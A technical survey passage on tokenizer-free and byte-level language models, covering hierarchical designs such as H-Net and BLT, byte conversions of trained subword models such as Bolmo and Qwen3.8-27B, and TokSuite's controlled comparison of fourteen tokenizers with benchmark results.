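The subword models have 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The hierarchical models, except those with fixed-length patches, clearly beat the flat ones and matched or slightly beat the subword baseline. But in English, a single stage of learned boundaries did no better than a simple rule based on spaces. Most of the improvement over flat models came from the hierarchy, and adding a second stage produced the further gain.

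Learned boundaries were more useful in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The two-stage H-Net reached 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.740 for a Transformer with Llama 3's tokenizer and 0.748 for the H-Net that relies on spaces. On computer code, the two H-Nets were nearly equal, at 0.316, and both beat the Transformer's 0.338.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT at a larger scale, training models of 8 billion parameters with equal compute on about 4.5 trillion bytes. BLT averaged 61.1 on seven tests, including programming, compared with 60.0 for a model with Llama 3's tokenizer, and scored higher on four of the seven. A version of BLT that split text at spaces averaged 58.0 but needed less compute to run because its patches were longer, at 6.1 bytes on average.

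Longer patches also free compute for a larger backbone. With the same inference compute per byte, Pagnoni and colleagues could replace a 3.6-billion-parameter model that used Llama 2's tokenizer with a 6.6-billion-parameter BLT whose patches averaged eight bytes. The subword model did better with little training, but BLT overtook it at about 1 trillion bytes of training data. Developers of subword models have much less scope to lengthen tokens, because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, but its average token is only 4.4 bytes long, up from 3.7.

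Neitemeier and colleagues at Aleph Alpha confirmed the general result on a mixture of English, German, code and mathematics. At 1 billion parameters and equal compute, their H-Net averaged 40.2% on eight tests, while subword models averaged 36.8% with either Qwen's tokenizer or one fitted to the training data. At three times the compute per byte, H-Net averaged 47.3% and the better subword model 44.3%.

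### What the FLOP counts include

These margins are small enough that the method of counting FLOP matters. Pagnoni and colleagues count an embedding lookup as zero FLOP, since it only copies a row. Hwang and colleagues follow the 2022 Chinchilla study's method, which counts the lookup as a full matrix multiplication. For their smaller subword model, that would add 2 × 50,257 × 1,536, or about 154 million FLOP per token, roughly 8% of the total. If they applied the method unchanged, the byte models were given a larger compute budget than the subword model actually used. The error would be larger for a model with a larger vocabulary and the same size of backbone.

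BLT's FLOP count includes the encoder, backbone and decoder but omits the small model that sets the patch boundaries, so it understates BLT's compute. The small model has 100 million parameters and needs about 0.2 billion FLOP per byte. The 8-billion-parameter BLT needs about 3.6 billion when its patches average 4.5 bytes, so the omission is about 6% of the compute needed to run it. The share is smaller during training, because the small model only makes predictions while the main model is also being trained.

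Models matched in FLOPs can still differ in speed. Developers have spent years optimizing software for subword Transformers, and Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that their own code may not yet be as efficient.

### Steering the patches

In work from 2026, researchers have tried to control patch length and placement more precisely. When Neitemeier and colleagues trained H-Net with a target of five bytes per patch, its patches averaged 3.95 bytes. Shorter patches mean more backbone steps and therefore more compute, which would have made their comparison unfair. Raising the weight of the ratio loss from 0.03 to 1 brought the average to 4.97.

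They also measured whether boundaries tend to fall before bytes that are hard to predict. Their score divides the average difficulty of the byte after a boundary by the average difficulty of all bytes, so boundaries unrelated to difficulty score about 1. H-Net scored 1.19, and their own variant, SOMBRERO, scored about 3. SOMBRERO applies the smoothing to every byte instead of every patch, and an added training term makes a boundary more likely wherever the model gave the correct next byte a low probability. Given "123456789" repeated many times, it soon stopped placing boundaries, then started again when a digit was missing.

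SOMBRERO reduced the error from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte at 1 billion parameters. At 2.2 billion parameters and three times the compute per byte, both designs reached 0.613, although SOMBRERO's boundaries still matched the difficult bytes much better. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that boundary placement matters less when the encoder and decoder are stronger. If so, the exact placement may matter little in the largest models, as long as the patches aren't all the same length.

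In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) kept the target at five bytes per patch for the first 60% of training and then raised it gradually to 6.5, so that the model would learn easy compression before hard compression. They report steadier training and better final scores than with a fixed target.

In *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026) use a range instead of a single target for the share of bytes that start a patch. Their model incurs no penalty while that share is between 26.1% and 33.3%, which means patches average 3.0 to 3.8 bytes.

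### Writing one byte at a time

When generating text, a hierarchical model saves backbone steps by reusing the last backbone output until the next boundary. But it still runs its decoder one byte at a time, which Owodunni and colleagues identify as a bottleneck. They added a second output network that proposes several further bytes of the current patch at once. The program accepts these from left to right as long as the model gives each a probability of at least 0.9. With a 373-million-parameter model, the program accepted about half of the proposed bytes. On three of four writing tasks, the method gave one of the best available combinations of speed and quality.

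Flat models can use a similar shortcut, since most bytes inside a word are easy to guess. Wang and colleagues simulated a set-up in which a 200-million-parameter model drafts text and a 1-billion-parameter model checks many positions at once. The byte model accepted 9.5 bytes per check, the same amount of text as the 2.8 tokens accepted by the subword model. Checking drafts could therefore remove much of the delay from writing byte by byte, although the larger model still has to process every byte.

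### Has tokenization gone, or moved?

Hwang and colleagues describe H-Net as a truly end-to-end model without a tokenizer, and Pagnoni and colleagues call BLT tokenizer-free. Minixhofer and colleagues instead call both designs "latent tokenizer" language models, because each still cuts text into units for its backbone, but does so inside the model.

A byte-level model built from scratch has no fixed vocabulary. A patch has no integer ID or row in an embedding table, so "eorge R.R. Martin" can be a patch without being listed in advance. The model computes the patch's vector from its bytes, and the decoder still has access to those bytes when it generates text, whereas a subword model has to learn the spelling of its tokens indirectly.

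BLT and H-Net also place each boundary using only the text so far, while BPE also uses the text that follows. They divide "Hello wor" the same way whether or not "ld" follows, which removes the cause of the errors that subword models make when a prompt ends mid-word. But this makes some boundaries harder to place, as Minixhofer and colleagues illustrate with "flowerbed". The natural place to cut is after "flower", but a model that can't look ahead has to decide whether to cut there without access to the next letter, which could be "b" or the "s" of "flowers".

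BLT still segments text, largely outside the main model. A separately trained network sets the boundaries during data loading, which Pagnoni and colleagues call a preprocessing step. BLT also keeps something like a vocabulary in its hash tables, which store vectors for strings of three to eight bytes. In a test at 1 billion parameters, these tables lowered the error from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte, and Pagnoni and colleagues consider them vital for matching subword models. BLT is therefore better described as moving the tokenizer than removing it. H-Net has a stronger claim to removing it, because it learns its boundaries from the prediction task, but people still choose the target segment length.

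Flat models seem to learn a segmentation even though none is built in. Wang and colleagues had their 1-billion-parameter byte model copy phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words. They then averaged the internal vectors over groups of about four bytes and ran seven of the model's 28 layers, near the end, on only these averages. The model's scores stayed close to normal without retraining, while the same averaging made a subword model perform much worse. Because a second byte model chose the groups, the experiment shows that the late layers can work with larger units but doesn't show that the model contains a ready-made tokenizer.

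All of these models also still use UTF-8, which favours the Latin alphabet. A flat byte model needs 18 steps for the Chinese version of the cat sentence, which is only four tokens for Qwen3.5.

### Flat models under the five tests

The code test can fail to detect a flat byte model. Hwang and colleagues' flat Transformer uses standard layers, so by Hugging Face's definition a developer could build such a model by setting the vocabulary size to 256. MambaByte needs different layer code because it uses Mamba layers, not because it reads bytes. Wang and colleagues' hash tables add new code at the input.

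On the shape test, the outer matrices change a lot, but the backbone doesn't have to change. The reuse test doesn't apply, because a model trained from scratch has no old weights. The learning test doesn't give a clear answer, because nobody fits a tokenizer to data and the model learns any larger units itself, but the byte boundaries are fixed. The compute test shows the clearest change, with about 4.6 times as many backbone steps for English text.

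### Hierarchical models under the five tests

BLT and H-Net do not fit any existing definition of a subword model's layers, because they need code for an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder, and the matrices in those parts. They therefore count as a change under both the code test and the shape test. The backbone can still be an ordinary Transformer of any size. As with flat models, there are no old weights to reuse.

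H-Net and BLT differ on the learning test because H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of its weights, while BLT takes them from another model. Adjusting the threshold would change BLT's segmentation without altering any weights.

Designers can set the compute per byte by choosing the patch size, whereas in a subword model it depends on the vocabulary. With patches of about 4.5 bytes, the backbone takes about as many steps as it would with subword tokens, and with eight-byte patches it takes little more than half as many. The encoder and decoder still process every byte.

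## Can a trained subword model be converted to bytes?

Training a byte-level model from scratch uses compute to relearn what existing subword models have already learned. Byteification avoids most of this compute by converting a trained subword model into a byte-level one.

Two recent conversions switch a trained model from subwords to bytes in opposite ways. Bolmo, from December 2025, adds new networks around the old backbone, so the backbone still receives units about as long as a token. A November 2026 conversion of Qwen3.8-27B adds no networks and runs the old backbone on every byte. Both models kept most of their original ability. A subword model can therefore learn to read bytes without a new architecture, but the converted Qwen model generates text at about a quarter of its former speed.

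### The parts Bolmo adds

The Allen Institute for AI, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, made Bolmo 7B from Olmo 3 7B and Bolmo 1B from the older OLMo 2 1B. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) describes the large central network as still being Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues replaced what surrounds it, and Bolmo now processes text in five steps:

1. Each byte gets an embedding. The model adds a row from the old subword embedding table, the one for the longest old token that ends at this byte. At the "t" of "The cat", that is probably " cat".
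2. A local encoder combines each byte's vector with information from earlier bytes. It has a single mLSTM layer, which carries a memory of fixed size, as the Mamba layers in H-Net do, and a feed-forward part.
3. A boundary predictor decides after which bytes a patch ends.
4. The backbone receives the vector of each patch's last byte, where it used to receive a token's embedding.
5. The model adds the backbone's output to each byte's own vector, and a local decoder with four mLSTM layers predicts the next byte.

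Bolmo therefore still has its predecessor's vocabulary, although it no longer uses it to split text. Minixhofer and colleagues say a larger encoder could do the same job, but looking up an old embedding takes almost no computation.

Removing the old output layer helps offset the parameters added by the new networks. Bolmo 7B has about 330 million more parameters than Olmo 3 7B (4.5%), while Bolmo 1B has about 10 million fewer than OLMo 2 1B.

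### One byte of lookahead

The boundary predictor uses the same cosine formula as H-Net, but it reads one byte ahead to match a subword tokenizer's boundaries. In "flowerbed", for example, it can end a patch after "flower". A version of H-Net's rule trained to match the same boundaries would detect this one only at the "b" and pass on "flowerb".

When Bolmo generates text, it has no next byte to read, so its decoder instead chooses among 512 options, which are the 256 bytes with and without an end-of-patch mark. To generate " cat" as one patch, it picks the space, "c" and "a" without the mark, and "t" with it.

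Minixhofer and colleagues tested the lookahead on the 1B model after the first of two training stages. The scores are averages over nine tests. The original OLMo 2 1B averaged 59.3 on the same tests.

| Boundary rule | Agreement with the old tokenizer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's end, one byte of lookahead | 99.2% | 55.6 |
| Predict the patch's end, no lookahead | 96.0% | 42.5 |
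| Predict the next patch's start, no lookahead | 99.2% | 53.4 |

The first version scored 57.9 when given the tokenizer's own boundaries. Boundary errors at fewer than 1% of bytes therefore lowered its score by 2.3 points, which suggests that a backbone trained on one set of units is quite sensitive to where those units end.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens of text (about 43 billion bytes). Each part learned to stand in for something in the subword model:

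- The boundary predictor learned to cut where the old tokenizer cut.
- The encoder learned to produce patch vectors that have the same effect as the old embeddings. The program ran both through the backbone's first four layers and reduced the difference between the results.
- The decoder learned to give each patch the probability that the old output layer gave the matching token.

Suppose Olmo 3 gives " cat" a probability of 0.30. The decoder matches this if it gives the four bytes probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, whose product is about 0.30. The last probability is for "t" together with its end mark, which distinguishes " cat" from the first four bytes of " category". Patches and tokens therefore correspond exactly, so distillation does not need the approximations it usually involves when vocabularies differ.

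In the second stage, they trained all the weights to predict the next byte, using 39.3 billion tokens (about 173 billion bytes), and continued to train the boundary predictor to match the tokenizer's boundaries. They estimate that this is less than 1% of a typical budget for training a model from scratch.

The first stage is useful but not essential. Runs that skipped it predicted text somewhat less well, and the gap narrowed as training went on. The stage was mainly useful for testing, in a short run, whether a design for the encoder and decoder was good enough to replace the old matrices.

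### Bolmo against Olmo 3

Further training can change a model's scores even if the tokenizer stays the same. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore also trained Olmo 3, without converting it to bytes, on Bolmo's data for the same 39.3 billion tokens.

| Group of tests | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B, further training | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
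| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Short answers and completions | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo lost 6.4 points in mathematics, but Olmo 3 lost 5.5 from the further training alone. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the training data or settings rather than from the change to bytes.

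The same comparison makes Bolmo's gain on character tests less impressive. The training data included about 75 million tokens of exercises such as spelling words out and reversing them, and this practice raised the subword model's score by 15.0 points, compared with 19.1 for Bolmo. Three other byte-level models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored between 47 and 49 on these tests, below the original Olmo 3. Reading bytes evidently makes spelling easier to learn, but isn't enough on its own.

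The programming average also hides a mixed result on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Bolmo solved 40.6% of them at the first attempt, against 49.0% for Olmo 3, but with 16 attempts it solved 74.7%, against 71.1%.

When its patches are as long as Olmo 3's tokens, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3. Training Bolmo to make longer patches can close this gap, and at about 6.6 bytes per patch it becomes faster than Olmo 3. Enlarging OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary also made its tokens longer, but the output layer began to dominate the computation somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries.

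### Instruction training by addition

Bolmo was converted from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues added that ability without any training. Bolmo's backbone has the same layout as Olmo 3's, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and they could copy over the changes that instruction training had made:

new weight = Bolmo's weight + (instruction-trained Olmo 3's weight − base Olmo 3's weight)

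If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after instruction training and 0.48 in Bolmo, the new weight is 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51.

On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the base Olmo 3 scored 35.4% and Bolmo 31.1%. After the addition, Bolmo scored 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3 (66.9%). Evidently, the backbones stayed similar enough through conversion that a change made to one also worked in the other.

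A weakness of the method is that it leaves Bolmo's encoder and decoder as they were for the base model, because they have no counterparts in Olmo 3. If instruction training also altered Olmo 3's embedding table or output layer, and the backbone came to rely on those changes, the addition omits them.

To find out how often this would matter, Minixhofer and colleagues replaced the two outer matrices of various instruction-trained models with those of their base models. Prediction error hardly changed for many, including the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning. It rose substantially for others, and smaller models tended to do worse. A substantial rise predicts that the addition would fail, but they did not convert those models to check. Ai2 also warns that compatibility is not guaranteed for every model family.

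### Qwen3.8-27B with 384 vocabulary entries

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B to bytes without an encoder, patches or a decoder. The model's byte-level BPE vocabulary already contained a token for each of the 256 bytes. They deleted the merged tokens and kept the 256 byte tokens, 35 special tokens and 93 spare entries, 384 entries in total.

The embedding table and output layer shrank to about 2 million parameters each, which reduced the language part of the model from 26.9 to 24.4 billion parameters. At the start, the remaining rows of both matrices were copies of the old ones, and every other weight kept its old value. The configuration file still lists the same model type, so existing inference software loads the converted model. The conversation template is also unchanged, since the tokens that mark turns and reasoning were kept.

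The subword model's weights worked badly on bytes until Zhang and colleagues retrained them. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible byte values would give an error of 8 bits per byte.

| Text | Original | Bytes, before retraining | Bytes, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.587 | 4.43 | 0.549 |
| Chinese | 0.778 | 3.02 | 0.742 |
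| Code | 0.205 | 2.54 | 0.190 |

The final errors are slightly lower than the original's, but the test passages came from the same kind of material as the retraining data, so this isn't evidence of a better model.

English recovered quickly, with its error falling to 0.58 within 100 training steps, or roughly 55 megabytes of text. Chinese took the whole run to recover. In the original model, 99.4% of Chinese characters had never passed through single-byte tokens, so the model had to learn almost every character again as a sequence of three bytes.

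### Retraining on the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues retrained all the language weights in two stages. The first used a dictionary of 12,126 Chinese characters, a dictionary of words, and ordinary conversations. Afterwards the model could read Chinese but had trouble using it, and it translated none of 12 technical terms correctly from English into Chinese. The second stage added a large amount of Wikipedia text, and after 3,000 steps of this stage the model translated all 12 correctly.

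The original Qwen3.8-27B wrote the dictionary explanations and the answers in the conversations. In pilot experiments on shortening a model's reasoning, training the model on its own current answers left accuracy unchanged, while all four methods that used other people's text lowered it by 5 to 14 points. Human-written Wikipedia text made up 54% of the bytes the model learned to predict.

Training used 7.08 GB of text, of which the model learned to predict 4.77 GB; the rest was context. This took about 1,430 GPU-hours on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. Generating the training material took about 760 more GPU-hours on in-house machines, or 2,190 if outside services are included.

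The retraining used about 10²¹ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as Bolmo's training, although Bolmo was trained on about 30 times as much text. Qwen's backbone is more than three times as large as Bolmo's and takes a step for every byte, so each byte of training text takes far more compute.

### Scores before and after the Qwen conversion

Qwen3.8-27B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues tested both modes on the same processor. The IFEval row uses the strictest of four scoring rules.

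| Test | Direct, original | Direct, bytes | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 79.4 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 81.9 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
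| CUTE (English spelling) | 75.2 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 91.2 |

The differences were within the margin of error on MATH-500, HumanEval+ and MMLU-Pro in both modes, and on GSM8K with direct answers. This doesn't rule out small losses. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and with direct answers its margin of error allows for a loss of up to 6.7 points. The results also come from a single training run.

The clear losses, of about 4 to 6 points, were on Chinese exams in both modes, on school mathematics with reasoning, and on instruction following with direct answers. Zhang and colleagues gave the converted model no instruction training and suspect that this explains part of the last loss, but they did not test it.

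The byte version was much better than the original model at manipulating characters when it answered directly. Besides the gain on CUTE, its score on the Chinese part of EXECUTE, a similar test in several languages, was 93.9, up from the original's 81.6. Much of this advantage disappears when the original model can reason first, because it then spells words out before working on them.

At the same time, the model lost knowledge of Chinese characters. Its accuracy at picking a character with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and at counting strokes from 63.0% to 47.0%. Reasoning didn't restore this knowledge; with it, the original model counted strokes correctly 69% of the time and the byte version 34%.

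The byte version also got worse at languages outside the retraining data. In a small test of 22 languages with direct answers, it could copy a sentence in all of them but wrote acceptably in only 11, compared with 21 for the original. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the retraining data, which was only in Chinese and English, rather than to the use of bytes. The perfect copying supports this explanation, but they did not test it by retraining with more languages.

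### Slow output, repetition and broken characters

The converted backbone ran 24.3 steps per second, close to the original's 22.9, but each step produced one byte instead of a subword token. Output therefore fell from 33.1 to 7.7 Chinese characters per second, and from 115.4 to 24.3 English ones. Reading a Chinese document of 65,536 bytes took 29.6 seconds instead of 4.5, partly because the software for such long inputs was less well optimized.

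A small extra network that drafts several bytes ahead can recover some of the lost speed. On other hardware it made single conversations about 3.3 times as fast, which would still leave the byte version slower than the original.

The byte version also repeats itself. Zhang and colleagues found a repeated sequence of eight units in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% and 13% for two other models. The usual remedy is to lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This doesn't help with a vocabulary of 256 bytes, because nearly every common byte appears within a few steps.

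They tried to train the model to stop repeating itself. The first attempt reduced the share of bad answers from 11.9% to 7.7% but lowered accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems from 97.7% to 80.7%. Training first on the model's shortest correct answers brought accuracy back up to 92.7%. A further round cut bad answers to 0.2%, largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning. The model in the table had none of this later training.

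Sampling bytes at random causes a third problem. A Chinese character takes three samples instead of one, and a bad sample can produce the wrong character or a sequence that isn't valid UTF-8. Zhang and colleagues added a guard to the inference software to block invalid bytes and stop reasoning or answers that run too long. The old software can load the converted model, but it needs these additions to run it well.

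### Distillation into an H-Net-style model

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, used a design much closer to Bolmo's. They put the backbones of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 2 1B inside a model like H-Net, with a new encoder and decoder of four Mamba layers each, and gave the boundary predictor one byte of lookahead.

Their main departure from Bolmo is an intermediate model that reads bytes but still writes tokens. It keeps the old output layer, so the program can compare its predictions directly with those of the original. They trained this model in three steps:

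1. The encoder learns to reproduce the old token embeddings.
2. The encoder and backbone learn to match the original's predictions, using the tokenizer's boundaries.
3. The backbone stays frozen while the boundary predictor learns to imitate the tokenizer.

They then replaced the token output layer with a byte decoder and trained the model on ordinary text. The whole process used 125 billion bytes and ran on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors.

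The order of the steps matters. When Bao and colleagues skipped the first step, the Llama model scored 31.2% instead of 70.7% at predicting the last word of a passage. Training for all three goals at once lowered the OLMo-based model's average score by 7.3 points.

The finished Llama and Qwen models lost an average of 2.9 and 2.2 points across eight tests. Earlier conversions of Llama models had lost 3.0 points with H-Net, 4.5 with likelihood matching and 7.3 with the Byte Latent Transformer, though on different sets of tests. On the seven tests they share, Bolmo 1B scored 60.4, Bao and colleagues' conversion of the same OLMo model scored 58.1, and the original model scored 61.9.

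Performance fell much more on school mathematics, which is not in the eight-test average. The finished Qwen-based model scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 84.2% for the original. The intermediate model had scored 79.6% when given the tokenizer's own boundaries, so most of the loss came later, from the learned boundaries, the switch to writing bytes or the training on web text.

This conversion also inherited a weakness from the tokenizer. Its boundary predictor learned to end patches just before spaces, so when Bao and colleagues put a space between all the letters, the model treated every letter as a separate patch. On text with five kinds of distortion, the finished models scored lower than the subword models they came from.

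### The three methods side by side

| | Bolmo 7B | Qwen3.8-27B in bytes | H-Net-style Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Minixhofer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
| New networks | Encoder, boundary predictor, decoder | None | Encoder, boundary predictor, decoder |
| Backbone takes a step for | Each patch | Each byte | Each patch |
| Text used in training | About 216 billion bytes | 7.08 billion bytes | 125 billion bytes |
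| Imitation of the original | Matches its boundaries, internal vectors and probabilities | Trains on answers it wrote | Matches its embeddings, probabilities and boundaries |
| Main losses | Mathematics, mostly from further training | Chinese exams, facts about characters, many languages | Exam questions (56.0 to 51.8 on MMLU) |
| Speed of writing | About 83% of the original's | 21% to 23% of the original's | Not measured |

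Byte-level models built from scratch usually change both the units they read and the arrangement of their layers. The Qwen conversion changes only the units, and it kept most of the model's ability, so the new networks in Bolmo can't be necessary for reading bytes. They save computation by letting the backbone run about once for every four or five bytes. Without that saving, the flat models of Wang and colleagues fell behind subword models at equal training compute.

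The Qwen result may not carry over to every subword model. Qwen3.8-27B uses a fixed-size memory instead of full attention in 48 of its 64 layers, so longer sequences add less computation than they would in a standard Transformer. It is also much larger than the other models here, which may have helped it adapt. Since the groups used different models, data and tests, their scores can't show which method preserves more ability.

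### Converted models under the five tests

The code test separates the two approaches most clearly. Hugging Face tells users of Bolmo 7B to switch on a setting that runs code supplied with the model, because the standard layer definitions don't cover it. The converted Qwen model uses its old layer definitions, and all the additions it needs are in the surrounding software, which isn't part of this test.

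Both conversions change the shapes of the weights. The Qwen conversion changes only the number of rows in the input embedding and output matrices, as pruning the vocabulary would. The Bolmo conversion adds new matrices but leaves the shape of the backbone unchanged.

Qwen did poorly on the reuse test, as its error on English rose from 0.587 to 4.43 bits per byte before retraining. But English recovered within 100 steps, so most of what the backbone had learned must still have been there. The same test can't be run on Bolmo because its encoder and decoder start with random weights. The closest equivalent is the 1B model after the first stage, when its backbone was still unchanged. It scored 55.6 points, compared with 59.3 for the original.

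Bolmo partly passes the learning test. It finds patch boundaries with its own weights and no longer needs a separate tokenizer, but it learned to place them by copying a tokenizer. The converted Qwen model uses bytes as its units, so it doesn't have to learn them.

The compute test gives the opposite result from the code test. Bolmo has a new architecture but takes about as many backbone steps as Olmo 3 for the same text, plus the computation in its small encoder and decoder. Qwen keeps its architecture but needs about four times as many steps.

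## How much capability depends on the tokenizer?

Replacing a model's tokenizer usually involves further training, so any change in its scores reflects both the new tokenizer and the extra training. Comparing finished models from different companies is even less informative, because they also differ in data and size. A cleaner method is to train several models from scratch, varying only the tokenizer.

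### Fourteen tokenizers, one backbone

*TokSuite* did this with fourteen tokenizers already in use, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and the byte tokenizer of ByT5. Each model has a Llama-style backbone of about one billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens. The text was 40% English, with the rest split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models also started from matching random weights. To match the embeddings, the team merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list, gave each entry a random embedding, and started every model with the embeddings for its own entries.

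Lopardo, Salim and colleagues ran these models on a wide range of ordinary tests in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026). The table shows some of the English scores, in percent.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | ByT5's tokenizer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 50.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 64.9 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 50 |
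| BLiMP (grammar) | 78.7 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 50 |
| ANALOGICAL (analogies) | 36.1 | 82.3 | 78.2 | 25 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.9 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 25 |
| Average of 15 tests | 44.3 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 32.7 |

The best and worst models were 4.5 points apart on average over the five languages. The 46-point gap on ANALOGICAL comes mostly from one outlier, the model that uses the tokenizer from mBERT (Google's multilingual BERT). The next lowest score is 69.7. On MMLU, all fourteen models scored close to chance, so the experiment can't show whether the tokenizer affects that kind of knowledge.

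The byte-level model ranked twelfth of fourteen in English. It was trained on 105 billion tokens, which is only about 100 gigabytes of text when each token is a byte, while the other models were trained on between 216 and 477 gigabytes. Given this difference in training data, its deficit of 2.6 points against the best model is small.

Some low scores may come from information that a tokenizer destroys. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM, another multilingual model, turn line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces. Both models scored zero on the English part of XQuAD, a reading test on which the other twelve models scored between 2% and 11%. The loss of line breaks in the test's format may explain this. Google's older T5 is a clearer case. Its tokenizer has no token for curly braces, so the model is poorly suited to many programming languages.

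### In what sense the fourteen models are identical

*TokSuite* describes its fourteen models as having the same architecture. They do under the code test, since they all use one definition of the layers, but not under the shape test, since their vocabularies range from 259 to about 256,000 entries. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that this difference alone raises the total size from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

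Larger vocabularies add parameters, which could have been the real cause of the differences in performance. Models with larger vocabularies did tend to score higher, but after correction for testing five languages, the relationship was statistically significant only in Italian. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have about 250,000 entries, and the models that use them are spread across the ranking.

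All fourteen models took the same number of backbone steps, so they read different amounts of text. To compare models on equal text as well, *TokSuite* retrained four of them on identical text, which required between 100 and 170 billion tokens depending on the tokenizer. Their average accuracy on easy questions was 84%, compared with 86% for the same four tokenizers when the number of steps was equal.

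### Misspelled, restyled and romanized text

The team also wrote a test of altered text, based on 40 easy questions such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated the questions and then rewrote them the way people really type, with spelling mistakes, on a foreign keyboard, or in Latin letters instead of Chinese characters. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The test measures the share of its original accuracy that a model loses on the altered questions. A model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 72% of the altered ones has a drop of (0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 0.20.

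| Alteration | Average drop | Drop with ByT5's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Spelling and grammar errors, other languages | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Typos, scanning errors and stray spaces, English | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Typos, scanning errors and stray spaces, other languages | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Added accents and vowel marks, other languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Formulas written in LaTeX | 0.22 | 0.17 |
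| Decorative Unicode letters | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All categories | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Bytes help with small typos because a small change to the text changes only a few bytes. If someone types the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) with the space one letter too late, two neighbouring bytes swap places. mBERT's tokenizer splits the mistyped phrase into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı". But bytes don't help with decorative letters, which have entirely different byte values from ordinary ones. XGLM's tokenizer handles these best, with a drop of only 0.11, because its normalizer first converts them to plain letters. However, the normalizer also removes the difference between "²" and "2", just as lowercasing removes the difference between "Polish" and "polish".

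TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 English entries that looks ahead before choosing where to split text, had the smallest overall drop, 0.17. However, its model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76%, while the Qwen3 tokenizer's model had 88% and a drop of 0.26. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share it kept roughly estimates its accuracy on altered questions: 0.76 × 0.83 = 63% for TokenMonster and 0.88 × 0.74 = 65% for Qwen3. By this estimate, TokenMonster no longer leads, and all fourteen models lie between 62% and 67%.

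Chance also accounts for part of the ranking. When the team trained the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer from three different random starts, the average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The average drops for the fourteen tokenizers, apart from TokenMonster, range only from 0.22 to 0.27.

### The search for a good predictor

Training a model just to evaluate its tokenizer is expensive, so researchers have proposed many measurements that need only the tokenizer. Some count the tokens it produces for a text. Others measure how evenly it uses its vocabulary, or how often its cuts fall between meaningful parts of words, such as "play" and "s".

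Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 such measurements with the scores of 159 models in nine languages. They used the fourteen models above, 45 English models that Schmidt and colleagues released in 2024, and 100 small models of their own. None of the measurements reliably predicted the scores. The number of tokens that begin with a space had the strongest correlation with test scores, 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation. No pair of measurements explained more than 9%. Almost every measurement correlated positively with scores on one task and negatively with scores on another.

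Their own proposed measure shows how easily a small study can mislead. It uses which characters tend to occur together to rate whether tokens look like natural units of language. Across the fourteen models' English results, it correlated with performance at −0.85, more strongly than any earlier measure but in the opposite direction from the one they expected. It had no consistent relationship with performance across their own 100 models.

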